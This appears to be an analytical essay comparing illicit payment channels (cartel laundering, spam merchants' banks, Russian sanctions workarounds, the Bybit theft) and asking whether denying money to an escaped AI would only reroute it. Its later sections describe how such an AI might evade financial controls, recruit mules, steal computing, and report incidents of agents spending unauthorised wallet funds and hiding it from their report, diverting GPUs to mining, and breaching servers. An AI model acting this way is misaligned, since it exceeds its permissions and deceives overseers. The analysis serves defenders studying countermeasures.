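FinCEN (2025) attributes the rise of Chinese money laundering networks partly to restrictions in Mexico and China. Mexico limited dollar deposits to make laundering harder. The limits made it harder for cartels to use Mexican banks, so they looked for launderers in the United States. China's currency controls, which had nothing to do with drug money, increased the number of people willing to buy the cartels' dollars. Together, the restrictions helped create a channel that was faster than the old one and probably cheaper.

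Judging by the dates, China's controls seem to have mattered more than Mexico's limits. Mexico imposed its limits in 2010, but the Drug Enforcement Administration's annual assessments mention Chinese launderers working for Mexican groups only from about 2016. Xizhi Li, one of the pioneers, had been laundering Latin American drug money since 2008, however, so the networks were not entirely new by then. Europe is a rough comparison because it has many Chinese residents but no equivalent of the Mexican limits. Westmore's interviewees thought that Chinese networks had grown there too, but alongside existing launderers and without dominating the market as they do in the United States. Both restrictions may therefore have played a part, although the fentanyl trade, which relies on Chinese chemicals, could explain some of the difference between the two markets.

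The networks can also move large sums. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in 2019 that Chinese couriers often exchanged £300,000 to £500,000 at a time, compared with £50,000 to £100,000 for couriers working for groups controlled from India or Pakistan. The networks are unlikely to run short of buyers for dollars soon. The Wall Street Journal estimated that as much as $254 billion left China illicitly in the year to June 2024, around ten times the disputed State Department estimate of what traffickers sent from the United States to Mexico each year.

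Getting the cash into American banks is harder. Mayoral (2024), in *Chinese Money Laundering Organizations*, told the US Senate that the networks need many bank accounts. They recruit students and restaurant workers to open them, and place or bribe insiders who can open an account without a customer present. Stricter identity checks at American banks should therefore hurt even traffickers who have stopped using banks themselves, because their launderers still use them.

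Banks' reports give only a rough idea of the networks' scale and don't measure how much drug money they moved. FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* identified 137,153 reports from 2020 to 2024, covering about $312 billion. FinCEN searched for people with Chinese passports and for keywords that suggested a network, then removed false positives. The total includes transfers in and out of the same account, attempted payments and some legal money. Reports of suspicious cash deposits, which are closer to what a drug trafficker's launderer does, came to about $33 billion. FinCEN has since received more than 500 reports, covering $7.1 billion, in which banks themselves used the label it had asked for.

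A cartel that lost its Chinese launderers would probably return to older types of broker. If it sent $1 million a month and the fee rose from 2 to 12.5 per cent, it would pay another $105,000 a month. Westmore reports that traffickers using the black market peso exchange also waited at least six weeks for their money, while Chinese networks deliver within hours and often guarantee payment. With a six-week delay, the broker would hold about $1.4 million of the cartel's money at any time, and the cartel might lose all of it if police arrested the broker.

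China could damage this business by lifting its currency controls, as a participant in a workshop for Westmore's paper suggested. Chinese savers could then move money abroad through their banks, and the networks would have to charge traffickers enough to cover their costs. Westmore thinks China is highly unlikely to lift the controls because its government is worried about money leaving the country. She found no public evidence that the government directs the networks, which undermine its controls.

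### Spam merchants and their banks

Sellers who take cards have far fewer alternative channels than a cartel with large amounts of cash. Around 2010, online shops that used spam to advertise counterfeit medicines, watches and software could replace almost everything they relied on except their banks.

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed links from about three months of spam and bought goods from the advertised shops to see which bank received each payment. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for about 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A shop that lost its web address could buy another within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing the merchant account it needed to accept Visa or Mastercard could take days or weeks, and few banks wanted the business.

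*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied what happened when trademark owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Banks closed the accounts that the complaints identified, and some groups selling counterfeit software stopped trading. Medicine sellers coped better by finding new banks and screening orders for investigators, though the screening probably lost them some real customers as well.

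Hawala or a cheap courier would have been useless to these merchants, because someone buying pills from a spam email expects to pay by card and will probably leave if asked for banknotes. Closing the merchants' accounts worked because they depended on thousands of strangers who had no reason to change how they paid. A drug trafficker has to persuade only a few suppliers, who want his business, to accept a new method of payment.

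### Russian importers after December 2023

After the invasion of Ukraine, Russian companies could still pay many foreign suppliers through banks in countries that had not joined the sanctions. On 22 December 2023 the US government threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024 it extended the threat to transactions with many more sanctioned Russian individuals and companies, including the largest state banks.

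Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began asking for more documents and holding payments for weeks or sending them back. Losing access to dollars would have cost a Chinese bank far more than it could earn from a Russian importer, so even a small risk was enough to make it refuse. In August 2024 Reuters reported that intermediaries were charging up to 6 per cent for payments that had previously cost almost nothing.

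China's exports to Russia were roughly 15 per cent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier. They recovered later in the year, and the 2024 total of about $115 billion was around 4 per cent higher than in 2023. Importers had found smaller banks with little American business, hired payment agents or arranged to offset debts against each other. The A7 payments company, set up that autumn, served the same demand for ways to pay.

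The banks may not have caused all of the fall in March, since Russian demand for Chinese cars had grown unusually fast the year before. Trade recovered, but the threat may still have had an effect. If importers paid an average of 3 per cent more on $115 billion of goods, they would have lost about $3.5 billion in a year, even though nearly every payment eventually got through. A factory also loses money while it waits for a machine part, and trade figures don't record that loss.

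### Converting the money stolen from Bybit

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole almost $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, mostly ether, from the exchange Bybit. This was far more than most launderers could handle at once, and anyone could follow the funds on the public ledger.

The thieves still converted the ether quickly, moving more than $100 million a day. On 4 March, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said they had already exchanged 83 per cent of it for bitcoin. Most of it went through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains and has no central company that can turn customers away.

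Bitcoin is harder to freeze than a stablecoin, but North Korea can't buy much with it directly. The Bybit thieves still needed brokers who could turn more than $1 billion into ordinary money or goods. By one estimate, Chinese-language laundering networks handled about $44 million a day in cryptocurrency in 2025. At that rate, the networks would have needed about a month to absorb the Bybit money, even with no other customers.

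In late April, two months after the theft, Zhou reported that investigators could still trace about 69 per cent of the stolen money, though the thieves had not necessarily spent any of it. Investigators had lost track of 28 per cent, up from 20 per cent in early March, and exchanges and others had frozen less than 4 per cent.

### Frozen stablecoins and off-ramps

The issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze the tokens held at an address. In November 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million that investigators had linked to a scam and human-trafficking group in South-East Asia. Such a freeze is more like seizing money than closing a channel, because the owner can't move the frozen tokens elsewhere.

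Owners who expect a freeze can swap their stablecoins for ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them, but they then risk a fall in price. Ether lost more than a third of its value in the seven weeks after the Bybit theft, which is more than most launderers would have charged in fees. Stablecoins became popular with launderers partly because they avoid this risk, so the threat of a freeze can cost owners money even if their tokens are never frozen.

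The final step, exchanging tokens for ordinary money, is often the hardest. Brokers know that stolen tokens may bring them trouble, and sellers who admit that their tokens came from crime sometimes accept 10 to 20 per cent less than the market price. This discount is roughly the same as the high fees in the American cybercrime cases.

Off-ramps can recover too. ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the Panama Papers, has reported a surge in shops in Ukraine, Hong Kong, Toronto, Istanbul and Dubai that exchange cryptocurrency for cash, letting customers withdraw huge sums without a bank. After Xinbi, a Chinese-language marketplace for launderers, lost many of its Telegram channels in May 2025, it moved to other messaging services. It reportedly handled $17.9 billion by December and took in nearly twice as much as before.

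However, if a cash shop withdraws its banknotes from a bank, investigators may still be able to find the account. If it buys them from drug dealers instead, the thief and the dealer solve each other's problem, much as the cartel and the mother in Shanghai do.

### Comparing the channels

Users in these cases usually found a new way to move their money before they found enough people willing to accept it. The Bybit thieves could swap coins without anyone's permission, while a Russian importer needed a foreign bank to take a risk for him. Other things being equal, a channel is therefore hardest to replace when it depends on a few firms that have much more to lose than they earn from the illicit business.

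The size of the payment also matters. A state with $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency may have to use several of the channels in the table below at once. Entries in italics are judgements, and the rest are reported figures. Most of the fees cover a single step.

| Channel | Capacity | Speed | Fee | What is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts held by mules | *High until banks notice the pattern* | *Days* | *Unclear, as launderers include it in their own fee* | *A steady supply of new account holders* |
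| Cash couriers | *Low to medium* | *Hours to days* | *Varies with distance and risk* | *Couriers who won't steal the money* |
| Black market peso exchange | *High on busy trade routes* | At least six weeks | 10–15% | *Importers who need dollars* |
| Hawala | *Medium, limited by brokers' cash* | Hours to two days | *A few per cent on common routes* | *Trusted brokers and customers sending money the other way* |
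| Chinese networks | *Very high while China keeps its controls* | Hours | 0–6% | *Chinese demand for dollars, and mule accounts* |
| Front companies | *Limited by believable revenue* | *Months to set up* | *High once tax and running costs are included* | *A business with real customers and a credible history* |
| Card payments | *High* | *Days* | *Above normal merchant fees* | A bank willing to open a merchant account |
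| Payment agents for Russian imports | *High* | *Days to weeks* | Up to 6% in August 2024 | *Foreign banks willing to risk US sanctions* |
| Swaps between cryptocurrencies | More than $100 million a day after the Bybit theft | *Minutes to hours* | *Low* | *Very little* |
| Off-ramps for stolen cryptocurrency | *Medium, limited by brokers' cash and bank accounts* | *Days to months for large sums* | Discounts of 10–20% on openly criminal tokens | *Brokers who will accept stolen money in large amounts* |

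## Whether denying money to an adaptive AI would only reroute it

An AI system that escaped its developers' control would need computers to run on. If it rented them, governments could try to stop it by cutting off its money, as they do with cartels and states under sanctions. The AI might shut down for lack of funds, or it might find another way to pay.

Nobody has seen an adaptive AI reroute its funding after being denied money. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, explains that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of the environments meant to contain them, but that a full escape remains hypothetical. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, examine which financial controls an AI with cryptocurrency could avoid, but they don't estimate how much of its spending would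 move if one channel closed. Any answer is therefore an inference, mainly from human cases but also from tests of AI systems and a few incidents.

### The rerouting argument

The case for thinking that denial would fail has four premises:

1. The AI needs money that it can transfer to others.
2. It would look for alternatives at least as well as criminals do.
3. Usable alternatives exist.
4. Defenders close channels one at a time.

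If all four premises are true, every closure leaves some other channel open, and the AI finds it. But the channels still open may carry less money. An AI that used to rent 100 computers and can now pay for only ten has rerouted its money but still lost most of its computers. The conclusion that denial achieves nothing therefore needs a further premise, that the remaining channels have enough capacity to replace the closed ones.

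METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, made a related argument in its November 2024 "rogue replication" threat model, which describes AI agents that acquire computers, evade shutdown and multiply. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching the scale of thousands or even millions of human workers. It thought even weak agents could earn a lot from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to trick a company into sending money. A 5 per cent share of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

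This income depends on the channels that defenders would be trying to close. Victims of these frauds usually pay by bank transfer, so the AI would need bank accounts in somebody's name before it could collect anything. Several partial barriers can also add up to a serious one.

### Whether it needs clean money

An AI doesn't buy houses or file tax returns, so it doesn't need its money to look legally earned. Like a terrorist group or a sanctioned importer, it only needs its payments to arrive. It could therefore skip the full laundering cycle, which Ferwerda found to be the part of the market with the least competition.

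An AI's suppliers may be more careful about where its money comes from. A company that rents out computers and accepts a stolen card will probably lose the payment when the cardholder complains. If it accepts stolen cryptocurrency, an exchange may later freeze the coins. The AI therefore needs money its suppliers will accept, and they have more reason to question a $5 million order than a $500 one.

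Some of an adaptive AI's money might be lawful. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that received a cryptocurrency wallet containing a novelty token and promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. It probably couldn't have sold everything at that price, since a large sale would have pushed the price down. But an escaped AI with human admirers could hold funds unconnected to any crime, and checks on where the money came from wouldn't flag them.

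Authorities would then have to rely on identifying who was spending. Anti-money-laundering rules are not well suited to this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce between AI agents, points out that identity checks assume a human account holder, and that it is unclear who the customer is when an agent controls the account. The customer could be the person or company that deployed the agent, but an escaped AI would have no such customer behind it. This would give a bank good reason to close the account if it noticed.

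### Tests of finding money and accounts

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI systems on the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and renting computers from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

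The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but had more trouble copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. All the tasks were simplified, and the Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself spontaneously.

If an escape took five steps and each worked 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 8 per cent of the time. But software can easily try again, and thirty independent attempts would give it a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a bank that catches one false application will look harder at the next, so the true figure would be lower. It would also depend on how many times the AI could fail before somebody found it.

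These results cover models released up to October 2025, and scores were still rising, so current models would probably do better. In a later case, the Institute had to work with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what an AI agent had left there. DataCentreNews UK reports that the model configurations involved were not commercially available, but the case pointed to growing risks for identity checks and software supply chains.

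A small incident at OpenAI is closer to displacement. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that on 26 June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a trading app working on a test version of Ethereum. The model needed test tokens to pay the network's fees, but it had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. It first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it checked 362 wallets whose passwords were already public, found one with enough tokens and spent some of them. It left this out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the spending only in an audit on 25 September.

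The tokens had almost no real value, and the model treated this as one reason to go ahead in its logged reasoning about whether it had permission. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do with real money. It is better evidence about whether a model would search for alternatives, because this one switched from one source of funds to another without anyone suggesting it. It is also discouraging that OpenAI took three months to notice, even though it had complete records of the model's actions.

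AI agents can also lose money through mistakes or theft. Marino and Juels mention one that meant to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that lost about $100,000 to an attacker who had fed it false commands. Bank customers can sometimes reverse a payment, but neither agent could. An escaped AI also couldn't go to the police, and thieves would presumably target it if it had a lot of money and was easy to deceive.

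An AI might be better or worse than a criminal at finding alternative channels, depending on the kind of search. It could read the terms of 1,000 payment services in an afternoon, which would take a trafficker much longer, but the trafficker may be able to reach a broker through a relative.

### Channels that need people

Most channels that criminals use require someone to appear in person. The entries in the table are judgements based on how people use these channels.

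| Channel | What the AI would need from people | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Someone to collect, carry and hand over banknotes | The courier keeps the money |
| Hawala | An introduction, and someone to deal with the broker | The broker refuses a stranger |
| Front company | Named owners, premises, staff and a bank account | The named owner takes over the company |
| Bank account or card | Someone who passes the identity checks | The bank closes the account, or its holder empties it |
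| Payment system for AI agents | A person or company behind the account | The owner or the provider cuts off access |
| Cryptocurrency | Nobody, to hold and send it | Sellers refuse it, or an issuer freezes it |

Marino and Juels expect that some suppliers would do business with an AI without realising it. An AI could also recruit money mules, like the depositors who paid drug money into funnel accounts, and send them instructions by message. Mules who never meet their employer have no easy way to tell whether it is a person or an AI.

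Recruiting people takes time, though, and each recruit can steal the money or go to the police. Recruits would also have less to fear from an AI than from a cartel. Traffickers may kill a courier who robs them, while an AI on rented computers would have to hire someone to go after him, and that person could rob it too.

Marino and Juels argue that smart contracts, the kind of program behind Tornado Cash, could solve part of this problem. A smart contract can hold a payment and release it automatically when the other side has done its job, so two strangers can trade without trusting each other. This works well when the program can check the result itself, for example that some tokens have arrived at an address. It can't check whether a courier delivered a bag of cash in Rotterdam, so the AI would have to trust somebody to report the delivery.

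Payment systems built for AI agents are newer. Visa, Mastercard and other companies have been developing ways for agents to make purchases for consumers. Marino and Juels also describe x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and the Agent Payments Protocol, which a group of payment companies introduced for both ordinary money and cryptocurrency. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI systems and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let an agent carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. Publishers wrote the listings, and the Institute did not verify their claims.

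An escaped AI would gain little from these systems directly, since it would still need an account that belongs to someone. The greater risk is that they make payments by software routine, so that an escaped AI's purchases would be harder to find among those of millions of legitimate shopping agents. *SoK* adds that launderers could pass money through a chain of agents to hide its real owner.

### Cryptocurrency and its sellers

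Ordinary money generally has to sit in an institution that can identify its customers and freeze their accounts, but an AI can hold and send cryptocurrency without one. Marino and Juels argue that blockchains remove this point of control, and that an AI could make payments unimpeded if it learned to avoid the controls that remain. Those are mainly off-ramps (services that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money), companies that hold coins for their customers, and stablecoin issuers. Marino and Juels accept that these controls can weaken their case, and that the public ledger sometimes exposes people who thought they were anonymous.

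The argument that an AI can avoid controls on off-ramps is convincing for sending coins but less so for buying things with them. If a computing company accepts cryptocurrency, the AI can pay it directly, but the company probably needs an exchange to convert the coins into ordinary money for electricity and wages. If exchanges become suspicious, the company has to charge customers who pay in cryptocurrency more or turn them away, so the controls can affect an AI that never uses an off-ramp itself.

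Launderers' capacity to convert cryptocurrency is unlikely to be the main limit. Suppose an AI earned $200 million a year from fraud, at the lower end of METR's "hundreds of millions". That is about $550,000 a day, or just over 1 per cent of the $44 million in cryptocurrency that Chinese-language laundering networks reportedly handled each day in 2025. Those networks could easily absorb the money if they were willing to deal with the AI.

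Buying $200 million of computing from companies that ask no questions would be much harder. An AI with a large budget would be in a position like that of the Bybit thieves, for whom swapping coins was the easy part. An AI that needed only a few computers could try many small sellers, moving on whenever one refused. The rerouting argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that needs $5,000 a month than for one that needs $15 million.

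### Fees, capacity and delay

A criminal gives up when the business stops being worth the risk. A trafficker might take in $200,000 a month and spend $140,000 on drugs and wages. If he won't take the risk for less than $20,000 a month, he quits once launderers charge more than 20 per cent of his takings.

An AI might have no use for profit. If it earns the same $200,000 and needs $50,000 of computing to pursue its aim, it can carry on until the fee reaches 75 per cent:

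highest bearable fee = 1 − (cost of computing ÷ income)

At a fee of 30 per cent, the trafficker has left the business, but the AI still has $140,000, nearly three times what it needs. Measures that work by making crime unprofitable could therefore fail completely against the AI.

Fees matter more if the AI struggles to earn money. If companies got better at spotting fraud and the AI's income fell to $60,000, the highest fee it could afford would drop to about 17 per cent. At 30 per cent, it would have only $42,000 left and would have to give up some of its computers. If it needs those computers to earn money, its income would then fall further and it would have to give up more. Better fraud prevention would therefore make expensive payment channels a real obstacle, even though neither might be enough alone.

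A limit on how much money an AI can move constrains it however much it has. If the AI needs $50,000 of computing a month but can get only $30,000 to its suppliers, it can pay for three-fifths of what it needs, whether its wallet holds $60,000 or $60 million. Authorities trying to deny money to an AI should therefore care more about how much the remaining channels can carry than about what they cost to use.

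Delaying payments is less reliable. If payments took six weeks to arrive, as they did for traffickers using the black market peso exchange, the AI would need a reserve of about $70,000 to cover its bills in the meantime. Without one, it could lose its computers before the first payment reached the supplier. Once it had a reserve, a steady delay would no longer reduce what it could spend. Delays would do the most damage soon after an escape, or when a fast channel suddenly became slow.

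An AI might also survive a period with no money at all. A trafficker who can't pay his suppliers and staff for two months may lose them to a rival, but a stored copy of an AI costs very little to keep and could start again when funds became available, if something or somebody was there to restart it. Waiting would still be a disadvantage if it gave investigators time to find the copy or if the AI's aim had a deadline.

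The threat of punishment also affects an AI differently. Fear of prosecution probably drove many users away from Tornado Cash, but nobody can put an AI in prison. It might still avoid risky channels because discovery could lead to its shutdown. Legal penalties would mainly influence the people it dealt with, such as a seller who may stop supplying it rather than risk prison.

### Closing several channels at once

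Authorities have usually acted against one service at a time, which gave Garantex's customers time to move to Grinex. An AI that needed no sleep and could prepare several alternatives in advance might switch even faster than they did.

But whichever payment channel an escaped AI uses, it has to pay the same suppliers. A computing company that identifies its customers properly can turn the AI away whether it pays by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. If only a few companies could supply computing on the scale an AI needed, they would be as good a place to apply pressure as the spam merchants' banks were.

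METR argued that AI agents could acquire significant computing power without passing as a legitimate business, and could hide it well enough to make shutting the agents down impractical. If so, checks by reputable suppliers would not cover the sellers that mattered most. Checks would also do little against an AI small enough to run on a handful of machines.

Marino and Juels propose controls on the money itself, including spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, and human approval for unusual transactions. Spending limits and signatures are sensible for an agent whose owner still controls its wallet, but an AI that had created its own wallet could ignore them. A stablecoin platform might still require human approval for that AI's transactions, though Marino and Juels warn that an AI could deceive someone into giving it. They also want to avoid excessive controls, which would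 make blockchain users less willing to cooperate. Mexico's dollar limits show how easily such measures can hurt honest businesses, many of which may soon use software to pay their bills.

Closing a channel can also destroy evidence, because a payment for a computer may lead investigators to the computer. Levi and Reuter thought that controls on terrorist financing might be more useful for intelligence than for cutting off funds, and the same could be true of controls on an AI's money. If the police can already see an AI's payments, they may learn more by following them to its suppliers than by blocking them and waiting for the AI to appear somewhere else.

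### Stealing what money would buy

The AI could also steal what it needs instead of buying it. Criminologists would call this a change of offence, and it is the most serious problem with the premise that an AI needs transferable money. A cartel can't run on stolen bank balances alone, because it has to pay growers, smugglers and officials. But an AI's largest expense is likely to be computing, which it could steal over the internet.

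Human thieves already run up charges for AI services on other people's accounts. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* describes a startup founder, Colin Parsons, who woke up to $449 in charges for AI services after hackers got into his accounts. According to GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about 600000*, attackers stole a key, a password that lets software charge an account, from METR and used it to consume about $600,000 of AI services.

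An escaped AI couldn't keep itself running with stolen credits for AI services alone. The credits could get it useful answers from another model, but that model runs on its developer's computers, and the credits don't give the escaped AI access to run there itself.

AI has also made theft cheaper. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports a security firm's finding that AI agents working for a human criminal stole the records for about $25 per target scanned. Stolen cards would give an AI another way to pay, so it could steal money as well as the things it would otherwise buy.

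In other incidents, the AI system acted without a criminal behind it. Researchers at a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that ROME, an experimental agent, had diverted chips intended for its own training to mining cryptocurrency (earning new coins by doing calculations). Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains that nobody had told ROME to do this and that its task didn't require it. The researchers, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, attribute the behaviour to side effects of the agent's training. The incident shows that an AI can turn computing power it has taken into money, as well as money into computing power, though ROME probably wasn't planning to raise funds.

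In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an essay calling for slower AI development, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, warned that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, such agents would not need to rent servers, and cutting off their money would barely affect them. But this is a forecast, and the Hugging Face breach does not show that agents could keep control of millions of servers.

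None of these thefts is evidence that financial controls push AI systems into stealing. Nobody had cut off ROME's money, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a security test. Only the model that used somebody else's test wallet had first tried a permitted source and failed. An AI might also steal computing power from the start because it was cheaper than renting, which wouldn't be displacement.

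If controls pushed an AI into theft, financial data would make the controls look more successful than they were. Suppose an AI rents 100 computers. Tighter payment controls leave it able to rent only 20, and it hijacks another 60. Its spending has fallen by 80 per cent and no other payment channel has grown, so the displaced share measured in money is zero. But the AI still has 80 computers in total. Hijacking replaced 60 of the 80 rentals it lost, so the displaced share measured in computing is 75 per cent.

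Stolen computers are usually worse than rented ones. Their owners can switch them off or repair the weakness that let the intruder in, so the AI would constantly need new ones, much as Chinese laundering networks need new bank accounts. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that keeping access was one of the skills models were weakest at. Large AI models also generally need powerful chips with fast connections between them, so thousands of hijacked home computers are a poor substitute for one data centre. Denying an AI money could leave it with much less computing if owners of suitable computers secure them well, but otherwise the AI might only switch from renting computers to stealing them.

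The switch would harm more people, but it might make the AI easier to find. A company has little reason to investigate a customer that pays its rent on time, whereas Parsons had about 50 emails about the charges by the next morning.
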